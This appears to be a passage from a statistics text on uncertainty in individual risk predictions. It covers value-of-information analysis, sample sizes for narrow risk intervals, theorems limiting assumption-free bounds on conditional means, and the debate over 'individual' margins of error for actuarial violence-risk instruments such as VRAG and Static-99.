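The spread helps determine whether it is worth finding out more before acting. In the blood-pressure example with H = 20, treatment has a loss of 1 and the threshold is 5 percent. The table shows three patients, each with two equally likely values for their risk.

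| Possible risks | Average | Expected loss today | Expected loss if the doctor knew the risk | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% or 4.5% | 4% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1% or 7% | 4% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4.7% or 5.1% | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

All three averages are below the threshold, so the doctor treats none of these patients. For the patient at 1 or 7 percent, knowing the risk would let the doctor treat only if it was 7 percent, which reduces the expected loss by 0.20. Consulting a better model, or delaying the decision until one is available, is worthwhile if doing so adds less than 0.20 to the expected loss. For the patient at 3.5 or 4.5 percent, knowing the risk could not change the decision.

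Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of the distribution lies on each side of the threshold, and seeking more information if the split is close, such as 60 to 40. This can mislead, because the patients in the last two rows of the table both have an even split, but knowing the risk is worth 20 times as much for one as for the other.

More training data will seldom arrive in time to help the current patient, but it can help later ones. For 10,000 patients like the one in the second row, knowing their risks would bring as much benefit as avoiding 2,000 treatments. *Value of information analysis* compares such benefits with the cost of research. Vickers and colleagues favour this approach, but they note that it is complex and few researchers have used it for prediction models. A simpler alternative is to report the probability that using the model is better than the other strategies.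 *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses value of information to decide how many patients a validation study needs, though it measures the benefit to the whole population, not the uncertainty for each person.

A narrow interval for the risk is no reason to skip a new test for the patient, because the test reduces outcome noise, which the interval leaves out. Suppose a doctor knows that patients with certain features have a risk of exactly 4 percent, so the interval has no width. A test might still split these patients into two equal groups, one with a risk of 1 percent and the other with a risk of 7 percent. The result would then be worth 0.20.

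Researchers with a limited budget must also choose between improving a model and testing it on more patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, divide the uncertainty in a model's measured performance between the sample used to develop it and the sample used to test it. They developed a heart-attack model on 1,231 patients and tested it on 1,717. The development sample accounted for 78 percent of the variance in one measure of calibration, but only 26 percent of the variance in net benefit at a 10 percent threshold. Improving the model should therefore take priority if the goal is to quote accurate risks to patients, while a larger test would be more informative if the goal is only to select patients for treatment at that threshold.

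### Choosing a sample size for narrow intervals

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, show how to estimate interval widths before collecting any data. The researcher chooses the main features, describes how they are distributed in the population, and assumes a plausible logistic model. For a sample of n people, the variance of one person's estimated log-odds is then

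v(x) / n

where v(x) depends on the person's features and on the assumed population and model, but not on n. The margin on the log-odds scale therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for a simple average.

Their first example is a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, which uses three yes-or-no features. The number of people needed depends heavily on the aim:

| Aim | People needed |
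|---|---|
| A precise overall risk and little overfitting | 453 |
| An interval 0.15 wide for people with a risk of 0.13 | 1,224 |
| An interval no wider than 0.1 for everyone | 9,126 |

With 453 people, the interval for the highest-risk group runs from 28 to 70 percent. This is very wide, but every value in it is above the suggested treatment threshold of 6 percent, so the decision is the same throughout. Riley and colleagues conclude that 453 people are probably enough. For people with a risk of 6.3 percent, the right decision will remain uncertain unless the sample is enormous, but like the patient in the last row of the earlier table, they have little to lose from a wrong one.

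The case for a larger study would be stronger if the threshold were 20 percent. With 453 people, about 18 percent of the distribution for someone with a risk of 0.13 lies above that threshold. With 1,224 people, about 7 percent does.

Their second example, a model of kidney injury in intensive care, shows that risk estimates can be more uncertain for small groups. With ethnicity in the model and a sample of 795 patients, the average interval is 0.35 wide for Asian patients and 0.13 for White patients. With ethnicity left out and a sample of 511, it is 0.17 for both groups. The narrower interval does not make the estimates for Asian patients more reliable, because if their risk differs from that of White patients with the same test results, the interval describes the average risk of a mixed and mostly White group.

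The second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to events that may happen at any time during follow-up, such as breast cancer recurrence. In both parts, the predicted widths depend on the assumed model. Neither part gives a formula for machine-learning methods, which earlier research suggests often need larger samples than regression to produce equally stable estimates.

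## Whether the conditional mean can be bounded without assumptions

The risk intervals that Riley and colleagues recommend assume that a formula describes how risk depends on the features. Conformal prediction covers outcomes without any such assumption, but several theorems show that when features rarely repeat, no interval can do the same for the conditional mean and also shrink as data accumulate. An interval for the mean can then be much narrower than one for the outcome only if the analyst assumes something that the data cannot confirm.

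### Rare and enormous outcomes

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that, if outcomes can be arbitrarily large or small, no assumption-free method gives a useful interval even for the mean of a whole population. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by adding a rare, extreme outcome to a population, much like the argument that rules out conditional coverage. Suppose treatment costs in one population have a mean of $10,000, and a second population is identical except that one patient in a million costs $10 billion. The second mean is about $20,000. A sample of 400 would almost never include such a patient, so a method with 95 percent coverage in both populations must give an interval that contains $20,000 at least 94.96 percent of the time even when the true mean is $10,000. The same argument works for every mean above $10,000, so the interval has infinite expected length.

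Because costs cannot be negative, even a single observed cost gives a lower limit for the average. By Markov's inequality, a cost is at least 20 times its average at most 5 percent of the time, so an observed cost of 10,000 dollars supports a 95 percent lower limit of 500 dollars. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) also uses the restriction to nonnegative values to test claims about a mean when the variance may be infinite. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) covers populations in which extreme values are fairly common. The difficulty there depends on the effective sample size, which nobody can learn from the data alone, so a valid interval requires a known lower bound on it.

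A known range for the outcome removes the problem. If every outcome lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the population mean that is valid for any distribution:

sample average ± (b − a) × √(ln(2/alpha) / (2n))

For blood pressures between 0 and 300 mmHg, the 95 percent margin is 20.4 mmHg with 400 patients and 2.0 mmHg with 40,000. These margins are about 17 times as wide as those from the bell-curve formula, but they shrink at the same rate as the number of patients grows. More refined inequalities give narrower margins.

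The same calculation works for the conditional mean if there are only a few *profiles*, or distinct combinations of features. Suppose a model of a yes-or-no event uses only sex and five age bands, which makes 10 profiles, and 10,000 patients are divided evenly among them. Each profile then has about 1,000 patients, and the 95 percent margin for its risk is 0.043, whatever the risks in the other profiles.

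### When no two patients share the same features

Most models use measurements fine enough that no two patients have exactly the same features. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied this case for yes-or-no outcomes, whose range is known. She required only that the interval contain the true risk with probability 1 − alpha on average over patients, so it may do worse for some of them. She proved that any interval with this guarantee for every distribution must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, with at least the same probability. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer had published a closely related result in 2005.

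Suppose that everyone's risk is 0.5. A 90 percent interval has to contain the outcome at least 90 percent of the time, and the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probabilities that the interval contains 0 and that it contains 1 must therefore add up to at least 1.8, so it contains both at least 80 percent of the time. An interval that contains both and has no gaps runs from 0 to 1, even with data on a million patients.

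The same data could come from two very different populations. In the first, each outcome is a fair coin toss. In the second, the features fully determine the outcome, but the pattern is so irregular that one patient's outcome doesn't help predict the outcomes of patients with similar features. When no features repeat, samples from both populations look alike, with events for about half the patients and no visible pattern. In the second population, each patient's true risk is 0 or 1 and equals the outcome, so a valid interval for the risk has to contain the outcome. A method that cannot tell the populations apart must therefore produce intervals that contain the outcome in the first population too.

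Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, give a short version of the formal proof, which also works for the mean:

1. Draw a long list of M people and treat the list as a population. Nobody on it shares features with anyone else, so the average outcome for a person's features is that person's own outcome.
2. Draw n training cases and one new case from the list, allowing repeats. The interval must contain the new person's conditional mean with probability at least 1 − alpha, and here that mean is the outcome.
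3. These draws behave like draws from the original population unless the same person comes up twice. The chance of that is at most n(n + 1)/(2M).
4. Let M grow until this chance is negligible.

With 400 training cases and a list of a billion people, the chance of drawing anyone twice is 0.008 percent. A 95 percent interval for the mean must therefore contain the individual outcome at least 94.99 percent of the time in the original population, and a longer list raises this bound toward 95 percent.

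### The shortest possible interval

Barber also calculated how short the intervals can be on average. Let t be the true risk, the same for everyone, or 1 minus the risk if it is above one half. Let a be the permitted share of misses. The average length is then at least:

- 1 − a/(2t) if a is less than t
- t/(2a) if a is at least t but less than 1/2
- 2(1 − a)t if a is at least 1/2

The sample size does not appear. For a risk of 0.5 and 90 percent coverage, the minimum is 1 − 0.1/1, or 0.9.

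| True risk | Minimum average length, 90% coverage | Minimum average length, 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.0186 | 0.093 | 0.186 |

A short argument proves the value of 0.9. Let f(s) be the probability that the interval contains the number s. The interval's average length equals the average of f(s) over all s from 0 to 1. Suppose half of the patients, scattered irregularly, have a risk of s and the rest have a risk of 1 − s. Their data look the same as data from a constant risk of 0.5, so the average of f(s) and f(1 − s) must be at least 0.9. This holds for every s, so the average length is also at least 0.9. Reporting the full range nine times out of ten, whatever the data, would give the same 90% coverage and an average length of 0.9.

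The last row of the table is the blood-pressure patient's 1.86 percent chance of passing 160. A method can achieve the minimum average length for 95 percent coverage by picking a random number between 0 and 0.372 and reporting the interval from 0 to that number. The interval contains a risk of 0.0186 exactly 95 percent of the time. It usually extends past both the 1 percent and the 5 percent treatment thresholds, so it would seldom help the doctor decide. Barber's method applies a similar random rule within groups of patients who have similar estimated risks. The average length of its intervals approaches the minimum if the model learns the true risks as data accumulate, so the theorem does not overstate the difficulty.

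For numerical outcomes with a known range, the interval must still contain the outcome when no features repeat. In the blood-pressure example, a 95 percent interval without gaps must therefore average at least 47 mmHg in width, just like a prediction interval. The bell-curve formula gave 0.24 mmHg for the mean with 40,000 patients who had the same features. A set with gaps might be shorter, since it could consist of narrow slivers around common readings. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that even the total width of such a set is at least

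2(1 − alpha) × sigma² / (b − a)

which is 0.9 mmHg if pressures lie between 0 and 300. This limit is low, but more data cannot reduce it. It disappears only when there is no outcome noise.

### Using the median instead

A few enormous values hardly move a median, so the median avoids the problem that Bahadur and Savage found. The range from the smallest to the largest of 10 outcomes contains the median of the whole population at least 99.8 percent of the time, whatever the distribution, because it misses only if all 10 outcomes fall on the same side of the median. Larger samples give valid intervals that shrink towards the median.

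The *conditional* median, the middle outcome among people with the same features, is as hard to bound as the conditional mean. Medarametla and Candès proved that, when no features repeat, any assumption-free interval that contains the conditional median with probability 1 − alpha must also contain the outcome with at least that probability. The proof above works here too, because the conditional median for each person on the list is that person's own outcome.

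They also proved a partial converse. An interval that misses the conditional median lies entirely on one side of it, so it misses the outcome at least half the time. The median therefore falls outside the interval at most twice as often as the outcome does, and any 95 percent prediction interval is also a 90 percent confidence interval for the conditional median. Conformal prediction can therefore provide a confidence interval for the median, but the interval will not be narrow.

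Their simulations show when the extra width matters. With 5,000 cases and a 90 percent target, they compared conformal intervals with those from a quantile regression forest, a machine-learning method that estimates percentiles directly. On two of three distributions, both methods' intervals contained the median more than 99 percent of the time, and the unadjusted forest's were narrower. In the third, each outcome is 0 with a probability just under one half, and otherwise close to either 1 or −1, depending on the feature. The median is therefore never 0, but this is hard to detect from a sample. The conformal intervals contained the median about 90 percent of the time, and the forest's intervals 84 percent. The researchers designed this distribution to be difficult, so the result shows that the forest can miss the target, but not how often it would do so on medical data.

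### How often features must repeat

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied the cases between having only a few profiles and having no repeated profiles at all. They define an effective number of profiles, M, as the fewest that together account for a chosen share of the population, such as 90 percent. With a sample of size n, the average length of an assumption-free interval can shrink towards zero if M is far below n², at best in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), but it cannot if M is far above n².

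A sample of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. When M feature profiles are equally common, each pair matches with probability 1/M, so matches become likely only once n² is comparable with M. Matches are useful because two people with the same features but different outcomes are direct evidence of outcome noise.

Thirty yes-or-no features can form 2³⁰ profiles, or about 1.07 billion, while n² for 10,000 people is only 100 million. If all the profiles are equally common, the chance that at least two of these people share a profile is less than 5 percent, so the sample gives almost no information about noise. Barber's argument still works after subtracting that chance from the coverage. If everyone's risk is 0.5, a 95 percent interval must have an average length of at least 0.90.

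Ignoring constant factors, the rate M^(1/4)/n^(1/2) for 10,000 people is 0.06 with 10 yes-or-no features and 0.32 with 20. With 30 features it is 1.8, which is too large for a useful interval, and bringing it down to 0.32 would take 320,000 people. These figures treat every combination of features as equally likely, which is seldom true of real data. Lee and Barber point out that most combinations may be extremely unlikely, in which case the effective number of profiles is much smaller than the possible number. Adding a single measurement recorded to many decimal places would make the effective number large again. Knowing exactly how common each profile is does not lower Lee and Barber's minimum interval length, because the difficulty lies in how outcomes depend on the profile.

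Their method starts with any model's estimate of the mean. For two people with the same profile, it multiplies the model's two errors together. The noise in the two outcomes is independent, so it averages out of the product and leaves the squared distance between the model's estimate and the true mean. The method combines these products across all repeated profiles, adds an allowance for chance, and converts the result into one margin for everyone. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the margin is then wide. The method can work when M is larger than n and most new patients have profiles that nobody in the sample had, because the profiles that happen to repeat are a random selection.

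### Assumptions that make narrow intervals possible

If the mean is assumed to follow a formula with a few coefficients, it can be estimated without several patients who have the same features. In the earlier regression with 39 features, the typical margin of 7.4 mmHg for the mean would have been the same even if no two patients had the same features. But if the formula is wrong, more data shrink the interval around the wrong number. For example, if the true mean at age 80 is 3 mmHg above the best straight line, the interval will exclude the true mean with enough patients.

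Another option is to assume that the mean changes smoothly with the features, so that data from patients with similar features can be used when there are no exact matches. Statisticians measure smoothness by a number s, roughly the number of bounded derivatives the function has. With one feature and n patients, the width of the best interval shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(2s + 1)), apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 patients, that power of n is 0.025 when s is 2 and 0.046 when s is 1.

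The analyst has to know the smoothness s in advance. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, a method that is valid for every function with smoothness of at least 0.1 must have the width for 0.1, which is 0.46 in this example, even if the true function has a smoothness of 2. As the guaranteed smoothness falls towards zero, the intervals again fail to shrink with more data. The analyst cannot determine s from the data, because the same points could come from a smooth mean with noisy outcomes or a jagged mean with almost no noise. *Distribution free M-estimation* (2025) describes a related result by Donoho, that a sample generally cannot support a claim that a population's distance from a uniform distribution lies between two stated values.

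Recent work reduces some of these assumptions but keeps others:

- *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness* (2026) deals with yes-or-no outcomes when the smoothness of the risk is unknown. It removes an earlier condition on how smoothly the features themselves are distributed. The risk function must still belong to a smoothness class, and the method excludes functions that are almost, but not quite, in a smoother class, since those are the hardest to recognise.
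- *MiNCE* (2026) gives intervals for the mean with guaranteed coverage at any sample size, and their width shrinks to zero at all feature values together. The mean must be *band-limited*, which means that it contains no oscillations faster than a set limit. A related method in *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions* (2025) also requires the analyst to know the distribution of the features beforehand.
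- Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Infinite-Dimensional Functional Parameters by Highly Adaptive Lasso*, fit flexible curves with a penalty on complexity, then correct the bias that the penalty causes. Coverage was close to the target across their simulations. Their theory applies to large samples, and simulations can test only the mean functions that the researchers choose.

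### Changing the target to a local average

An analyst who does not want to assume smoothness can instead estimate the average outcome among patients *near* a given set of features. The simplest way is to divide patients into groups beforehand and report each group's mean, using the margin for a few profiles. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version without fixed groups, which keeps each past patient with a probability that depends on their similarity to the new one, then applies Hoeffding's inequality to those who remain. The resulting interval is valid at every sample size for any outcome with a known range.

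Jang and Candès (2024), in *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression*, do the same for medians and other percentiles. One of their examples uses 164 men who took different percentages of the intended dose of a cholesterol drug. The usual target would be the median fall in cholesterol among men who took exactly 50 percent. Jang and Candès doubt that such a population exists, so they suggest the median among men who took between 49.5 and 50.5 percent, with more weight on those closest to 50.

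Their main method computes a weighted percentile and has correct coverage in large samples. The relevant sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 10 patients have a weight of 1 and another 10 have a weight of 0.5, this is 15²/12.5, or 18. In simulations, coverage reached its target once this number was between 10 and 20. A second method guarantees coverage in samples of any size. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) relaxes conditional coverage for outcomes in a similar way.

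Local intervals shrink because they estimate the average over a neighbourhood of patients, which is easier than estimating the conditional mean for each patient. In the earlier example, a new test split patients with an average pressure of 135 into halves averaging 127 and 143. Without the test, a large study gives a narrow interval around 135 that is correct for the whole group but contains neither half's mean. Smaller neighbourhoods reduce this problem but contain fewer patients, so their intervals are wider. An analyst who reports a local average should say how wide the neighbourhood is, because the data alone cannot show how much the mean varies within it.

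### What held-out data can check

Lee and Barber note that an analyst can always check the coverage of prediction intervals on held-out cases. With 1,000 held-out patients from the same population, the share whose outcomes fall inside their intervals estimates a true coverage of 95 percent to within about 1.4 percentage points. The analyst cannot check confidence intervals for the conditional mean this way, because nobody observes the conditional mean.

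We usually cannot tell from a model's held-out errors how much is noise and how much is estimation error. The earlier standard deviation of 13 mmHg came from noise of 12 and a typical model error of 5, but noise of 5 and a model error of 12 would also produce it, as would noise of 13 and a perfect model. Patients with identical features make it possible to separate the two, because the product of two such patients' errors, which Lee and Barber use, averages the square of the model's error. If the model misses by 5, the product averages 25, and about 280 pairs would estimate this with a standard error of 10. Few medical datasets with many features contain that many exact matches.

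Without matches, the same difficulty applies even to limiting the model's average error. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no outcome with features that never repeat, any valid assumption-free limit on the average distance between estimated and true risks will almost always be at least the average of risk × (1 − risk). If everyone's risk is 0.5, that average is 0.25. Even if a model estimated every risk perfectly, no amount of data would allow its developers to certify an average error below 0.25.

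They also connect this problem to conditional coverage. Each patient can be given a score of 1 if their outcome falls outside their prediction interval and 0 otherwise. The conditional mean of this score is the miss rate among patients with the same features. A narrow assumption-free interval for conditional means would therefore let an analyst identify which patients' prediction intervals can be trusted.

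Held-out outcomes can sometimes show that intervals for the risk are wrong. If the intervals for 1,000 patients all lie below 10 percent and 150 of them have the event, many of the intervals must be too low. Agreement with the outcomes is much weaker evidence that the intervals are right. In the earlier clinic, where each patient's risk was either 1.9 or 8 percent, an interval from 4.8 to 5.1 percent for everyone would match the overall event rate but contain nobody's risk.

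One reason to base routine decisions on calibrated probabilities is that an analyst can check them against event rates in large groups. A doctor can support the statement "about 5 percent of patients with this estimate have the event" with held-out data alone. A doctor who uses a bootstrap interval to say that the risk is between 4.8 and 5.1 percent for patients who share all of one person's recorded features usually has to trust the model as well.

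## Whether wide individual intervals make risk scores useless: the dispute over violence prediction

Courts often have to decide whether to confine someone who might be violent again. Psychologists advise them using *actuarial risk assessment instruments*, which turn a fixed list of facts about an offender into a score. The psychologist then looks up what proportion of people with similar scores reoffended in a follow-up study. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* that these rates are too imprecise to use for any one person. Their central calculation is wrong, though many psychologists and psychiatrists found the argument convincing.

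### The argument against the scores

Hart and colleagues reanalysed two widely used instruments. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) has 12 items, and its developers built it from data on patients released from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Static-99 has 10 items, and the reanalysis used it to predict sexual violence. The VRAG data cover 618 people in nine categories, and the Static-99 data cover 1,086 people in seven. For each category, Hart and colleagues computed a 95 percent interval for the group and another for an individual member. Five of the VRAG categories are shown here:

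| VRAG category | People | Share who reoffended | Interval for the group | "Individual" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| 3 | 101 | 12% | 7–20% | 0–84% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

The group intervals come from a standard formula that E. B. Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n people reoffended, and z is 1.96, the interval is

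( p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For the individual intervals, Hart and colleagues kept p the same and set n to 1. Each interval was at least 79 percentage points wide, and even those for the lowest and highest categories overlapped. The researchers concluded that the margins of error made the results for individuals "virtually meaningless".

They illustrated the method with a card game in which the player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and wins otherwise. Over 10,000 deals, Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent interval of 74 to 76 percent for the player's share of wins. Over 100 deals the interval is 66 to 82 percent, and for a single deal it is 12 to 99 percent. They wrote that the player cannot be very confident of winning or losing any one deal.

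Part of this argument is correct. A poll in which 54 percent of voters favour a candidate may be enough to forecast the election, but a forecast that a particular voter will choose that candidate will be wrong 46 percent of the time. Hart and colleagues worried because courts used these scores to justify indefinite confinement and, in some American cases, death sentences. They admitted that their method was ad hoc but reported that it gave results similar to those of logistic regression in their pilot data. They also accepted the scores for low-stakes decisions, such as how often to schedule a person's appointments.

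### Why n cannot be 1

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that the formula is meaningless with n set to 1 when the rate comes from a larger sample. The 35 percent reoffending rate in category 5 comes from observing 116 people. Setting n to 1 treats it as if it came from observing one person, which could only give a rate of 0 or 100 percent.

The centre of Wilson's interval is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half, with weights n and z². When n is 116, the observed rate gets 97 percent of the weight. When n is 1, it gets 21 percent, and one half gets the other 79 percent. This is why the "individual" intervals look so alike across categories whose reoffending rates range from 0 to 100 percent.

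Such intervals also do not have 95 percent coverage. Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, point out that if the true risk is 20 percent and the analyst actually observes only one person, the interval contains the true risk only 80 percent of the time. It runs from 0 to 79 percent if that person does not reoffend and from 21 to 100 percent, which excludes the true risk, if they do.

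The card game has the same flaw. A player who knows that a quarter of the deck is diamonds knows that the chance of winning is exactly 75 percent, whether for one deal or ten thousand. As Mossman (2015) writes in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, an interval from 12 to 99 percent describes the uncertainty of someone who knows nothing about the deck and has drawn one card that is, impossibly, one quarter diamond. It does not describe the player's uncertainty about what the next card will be.

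Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, conceded some of these criticisms but said that they had had little choice, because the instruments' developers had not used logistic regression or survival analysis and so nobody could compute proper intervals for individuals. They argued that if the margins of error were not large, then they were unknown or incalculable, which was just as unacceptable in court.

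### The later attempts with regression

In 2010, Cooke and Michie tried again with logistic regression, using data on 255 offenders. They took the prediction interval for a new case from ordinary linear regression, applied it to the log-odds of reoffending, and converted its endpoints to probabilities. The intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and Cooke and Michie argued that more data would not narrow them.

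The linear formula contains the term √(1 + 1/n) from the blood-pressure example, which allows for the scatter of patients' readings around their average. Logistic regression has no such scatter around the line, because nobody has an observed log-odds. Each person either reoffends or does not, and the risk alone determines how much those outcomes vary. Imrey and Dawid reject these intervals, like the ones with n set to 1, because the formulas' coverage depends on assumptions that do not hold.

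In a 2013 study, Hart and Cooke followed 90 sex offenders for an average of 4.2 years, during which 16 were investigated for, charged with or convicted of another sexual offence. They fitted a logistic regression to four scores for each person and used a valid formula to compute a 95 percent interval for each person's estimated risk. The intervals overlapped almost completely, even between the high-risk third and everyone else. Hart and Cooke concluded that such instruments cannot estimate an individual's probability of violence with any reasonable precision.

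But these are ordinary confidence intervals for the conditional mean, the rate among all people with the same four scores. They are wide because the model estimates the effects of four scores from only 16 reoffenders. Imrey and Dawid suggest rerunning the published code with every offender counted ten times. If ten times as many offenders showed the same pattern, the intervals on the log-odds scale would be about a third as wide. The study is good evidence against using a model built on 90 people, but it does not show a limit on all risk scores.

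### Three meanings of "Jones's risk"

The two sides often used the word "risk" for different things. Suppose that Jones is in VRAG category 5.

| Question | What the VRAG data show | Would data on more offenders help? |
|---|---|---|
| Will Jones reoffend? | Either answer is possible | Hardly |
| How often do people in Jones's category reoffend? | 35%, with an interval of 27–44% | Yes |
| What is Jones's own risk, given everything about Jones? | Nothing beyond the category's rate | Not without further assumptions |

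Imrey and Dawid call the category's rate an "individualized" risk because the evaluator chooses the category to match Jones. They reserve "individual" risk for Jones's own probability, which may differ from that of everyone else in the category. Hart and colleagues seem to have wanted an interval for individual risk, but nobody can calculate one from data with only one outcome per person.

Imrey and Dawid show why with two imaginary populations, much like those behind Barber's theorem on the conditional mean. In one, everybody has a 60 percent risk of reoffending. In the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and 40 percent never will. An analyst who draws two people at random from either population has a 36 percent chance of seeing two reoffenders, a 48 percent chance of seeing one and a 16 percent chance of seeing none. The two populations also give matching probabilities for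 samples of any other size.

An analyst could tell the two populations apart by observing each person through five separate periods. Everyone in the second population would have the same result all five times, while a person in the first would have only a 9 percent chance of five identical results. Doctors can estimate a patient's own rate of migraines or epileptic seizures in this way, but a court cannot release Jones five times to estimate the risk of violence.

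Some people in category 5 surely have higher risks than others, but if the court doesn't know who they are, these differences give it no reason to treat Jones differently from the rest. Mossman and Sellke make this point and conclude that the court should base its decision on whether the category's estimated rate is above or below its threshold, even if the interval for the group includes the threshold. New information about Jones would be a good reason to revise the estimate.

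### Betting on a single penny

Mossman restates the VRAG data as a story about an inheritance. An aunt leaves nine jars of pennies to her two nieces on condition that they gamble with them. Their brother draws a penny from a jar, and the sisters bet on whether it came from the Denver mint. One sister names a price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it did, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. After 618 draws, the counts for the jars match those for the VRAG categories.

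If one sister's price is too high or too low, the other can profit by selling or buying, so the safest price is her best estimate of the share of Denver pennies in the jar. For the fourth jar, where 19 of 111 pennies came from Denver, Mary's price is 17 cents. Kathy knows that the share changed steadily over the years, so she combines data from all the jars. Her 95 percent interval for the fourth jar is 16 to 24 percent, and she would gladly buy at Mary's price.

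The fourth VRAG category has an "individual" interval of 1 to 86 percent. A player who used that interval as a guide to the next penny would find 50 cents an acceptable price for a ticket, and would lose about 33 cents per ticket on average. The threshold rule for preventing a harm works the same way, with c/H in place of the ticket's price. Both decisions concern a single event and can be made without predicting it confidently.

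The story depends on the next penny coming from the same jar as the earlier ones. An offender in another country, decades later, is not a random draw from the patients of an Ontario hospital. Mossman accepts this and notes that reoffending rates for the same score differ from place to place. Mossman also agrees with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting, an objection about justice that would still apply if the intervals were narrower.

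### Prediction sets for yes-or-no outcomes

A prediction set for the outcome itself can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, where 1 means that Jones reoffends and 0 that Jones does not. Only {0} and {1} are informative, because {0, 1} rules nothing out. Suppose the risk p is known exactly. The set {0} contains the outcome with probability 1 − p, so it has at least 95 percent coverage only if the risk is 5 percent or less. The set {1} needs a risk of at least 95 percent. For any risk in between, the set has to be {0, 1}.

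| Known risk | 95% set | 90% set | 60% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | {0} | {0} | {0} |
| 8% | {0, 1} | {0} | {0} |
| 35% | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | {0} |
| 48% | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | {0, 1} |
| 94% | {0, 1} | {1} | {1} |

Hanson and Howard used this fact in 2010 to answer Hart and colleagues. They imagined a test that divides offenders with certainty into a group with a 94 percent chance of reoffending and a group with a 6 percent chance. Such a test would transform the prison system, yet everyone in both groups would get the set {0, 1} at the 95 percent level. The width of the set is therefore a very poor measure of how useful the test is.

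They added that professional judgement has the same problem. An evaluator who calls one offender "low risk" and another "high risk" also implies probabilities. Unless "low" means below 5 percent or "high" means above 95 percent, both offenders have the same 95 percent prediction set. Anyone who rejects risk scores because of wide individual intervals should reject these labels too.

A conformal set can be narrower than the table suggests, because its coverage is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average across the population. If 5 percent of a population reoffends, reporting {0} for everyone gives 95 percent coverage, even if some members have a risk of 50 percent. A one-element set therefore doesn't prove that the person's risk is extreme.

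### What "uncertain" means in a study of heart disease

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, used such sets to sort patients with suspected coronary artery disease. They trained a model on part of a public dataset of 297 patients and built prediction sets with a 90 percent target, repeating the random split of the data 15 times. They treated a set with one element as a certain prediction and a set with both as an uncertain one. Combining this label with the model's estimated risk gave four groups among the 60 test patients:

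| Group | Patients | Had the disease | Average estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, certain | 16 | 15 | 86% |
| High risk, uncertain | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| Low risk, uncertain | 12 | 7 | 48% |
| Low risk, certain | 28 | 2 | 13% |

Lin and colleagues emphasise the 12 patients with low risk and low certainty. Seven of them had the disease, and the researchers say that the method can reveal high-risk patients whom ordinary models overlook. But the model had already given these patients an average risk of 48 percent, which implies about 6 cases among 12. A doctor who saw the estimated risks would have known that these patients were about as likely to have the disease as not, which the label "low risk" obscured.

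They also describe a patient with an estimated risk of 36 percent who received the uncertain label and turned out to have the disease. This is weak evidence that the label detected an unreliable estimate, because even if the estimate were exactly right, 36 of every 100 such patients would have the disease.

The label does help identify patients for whom a plain yes or no would often be wrong. Answering yes for high risk and no for low risk would have been right for 41 of the 44 patients in the certain groups but only 9 of the 16 in the uncertain groups. A clinic that had to report a diagnosis without a probability could reasonably send those 16 for further examination.

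A doctor who has the probability learns little more from the label, which doesn't distinguish between a risk known to be 48 percent and one the model has estimated badly. The label also ignores the treatment threshold. If a further scan is worthwhile at any risk above 10 percent, the patient at 36 percent should clearly have it. The "certain" label could even do harm. In the low-risk certain group, 2 of the 28 patients had the disease, and with so few patients the interval for that rate runs from 2 to 23 percent.

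### How precise the group rates are

Hart and colleagues also criticised the group rates, and this argument is stronger. The lowest VRAG category had only 11 people and the highest had 9. Many of the group intervals overlapped, so Hart and colleagues counted just three distinct levels of risk among the nine VRAG categories and two among the seven Static-99 categories.

But overlap is a poor test of whether two rates differ. VRAG categories 5 and 7 were put at the same level because their intervals, 27 to 44 percent and 44 to 66 percent, just touch. The observed rates differ by 20 percentage points, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if the true rates were equal.

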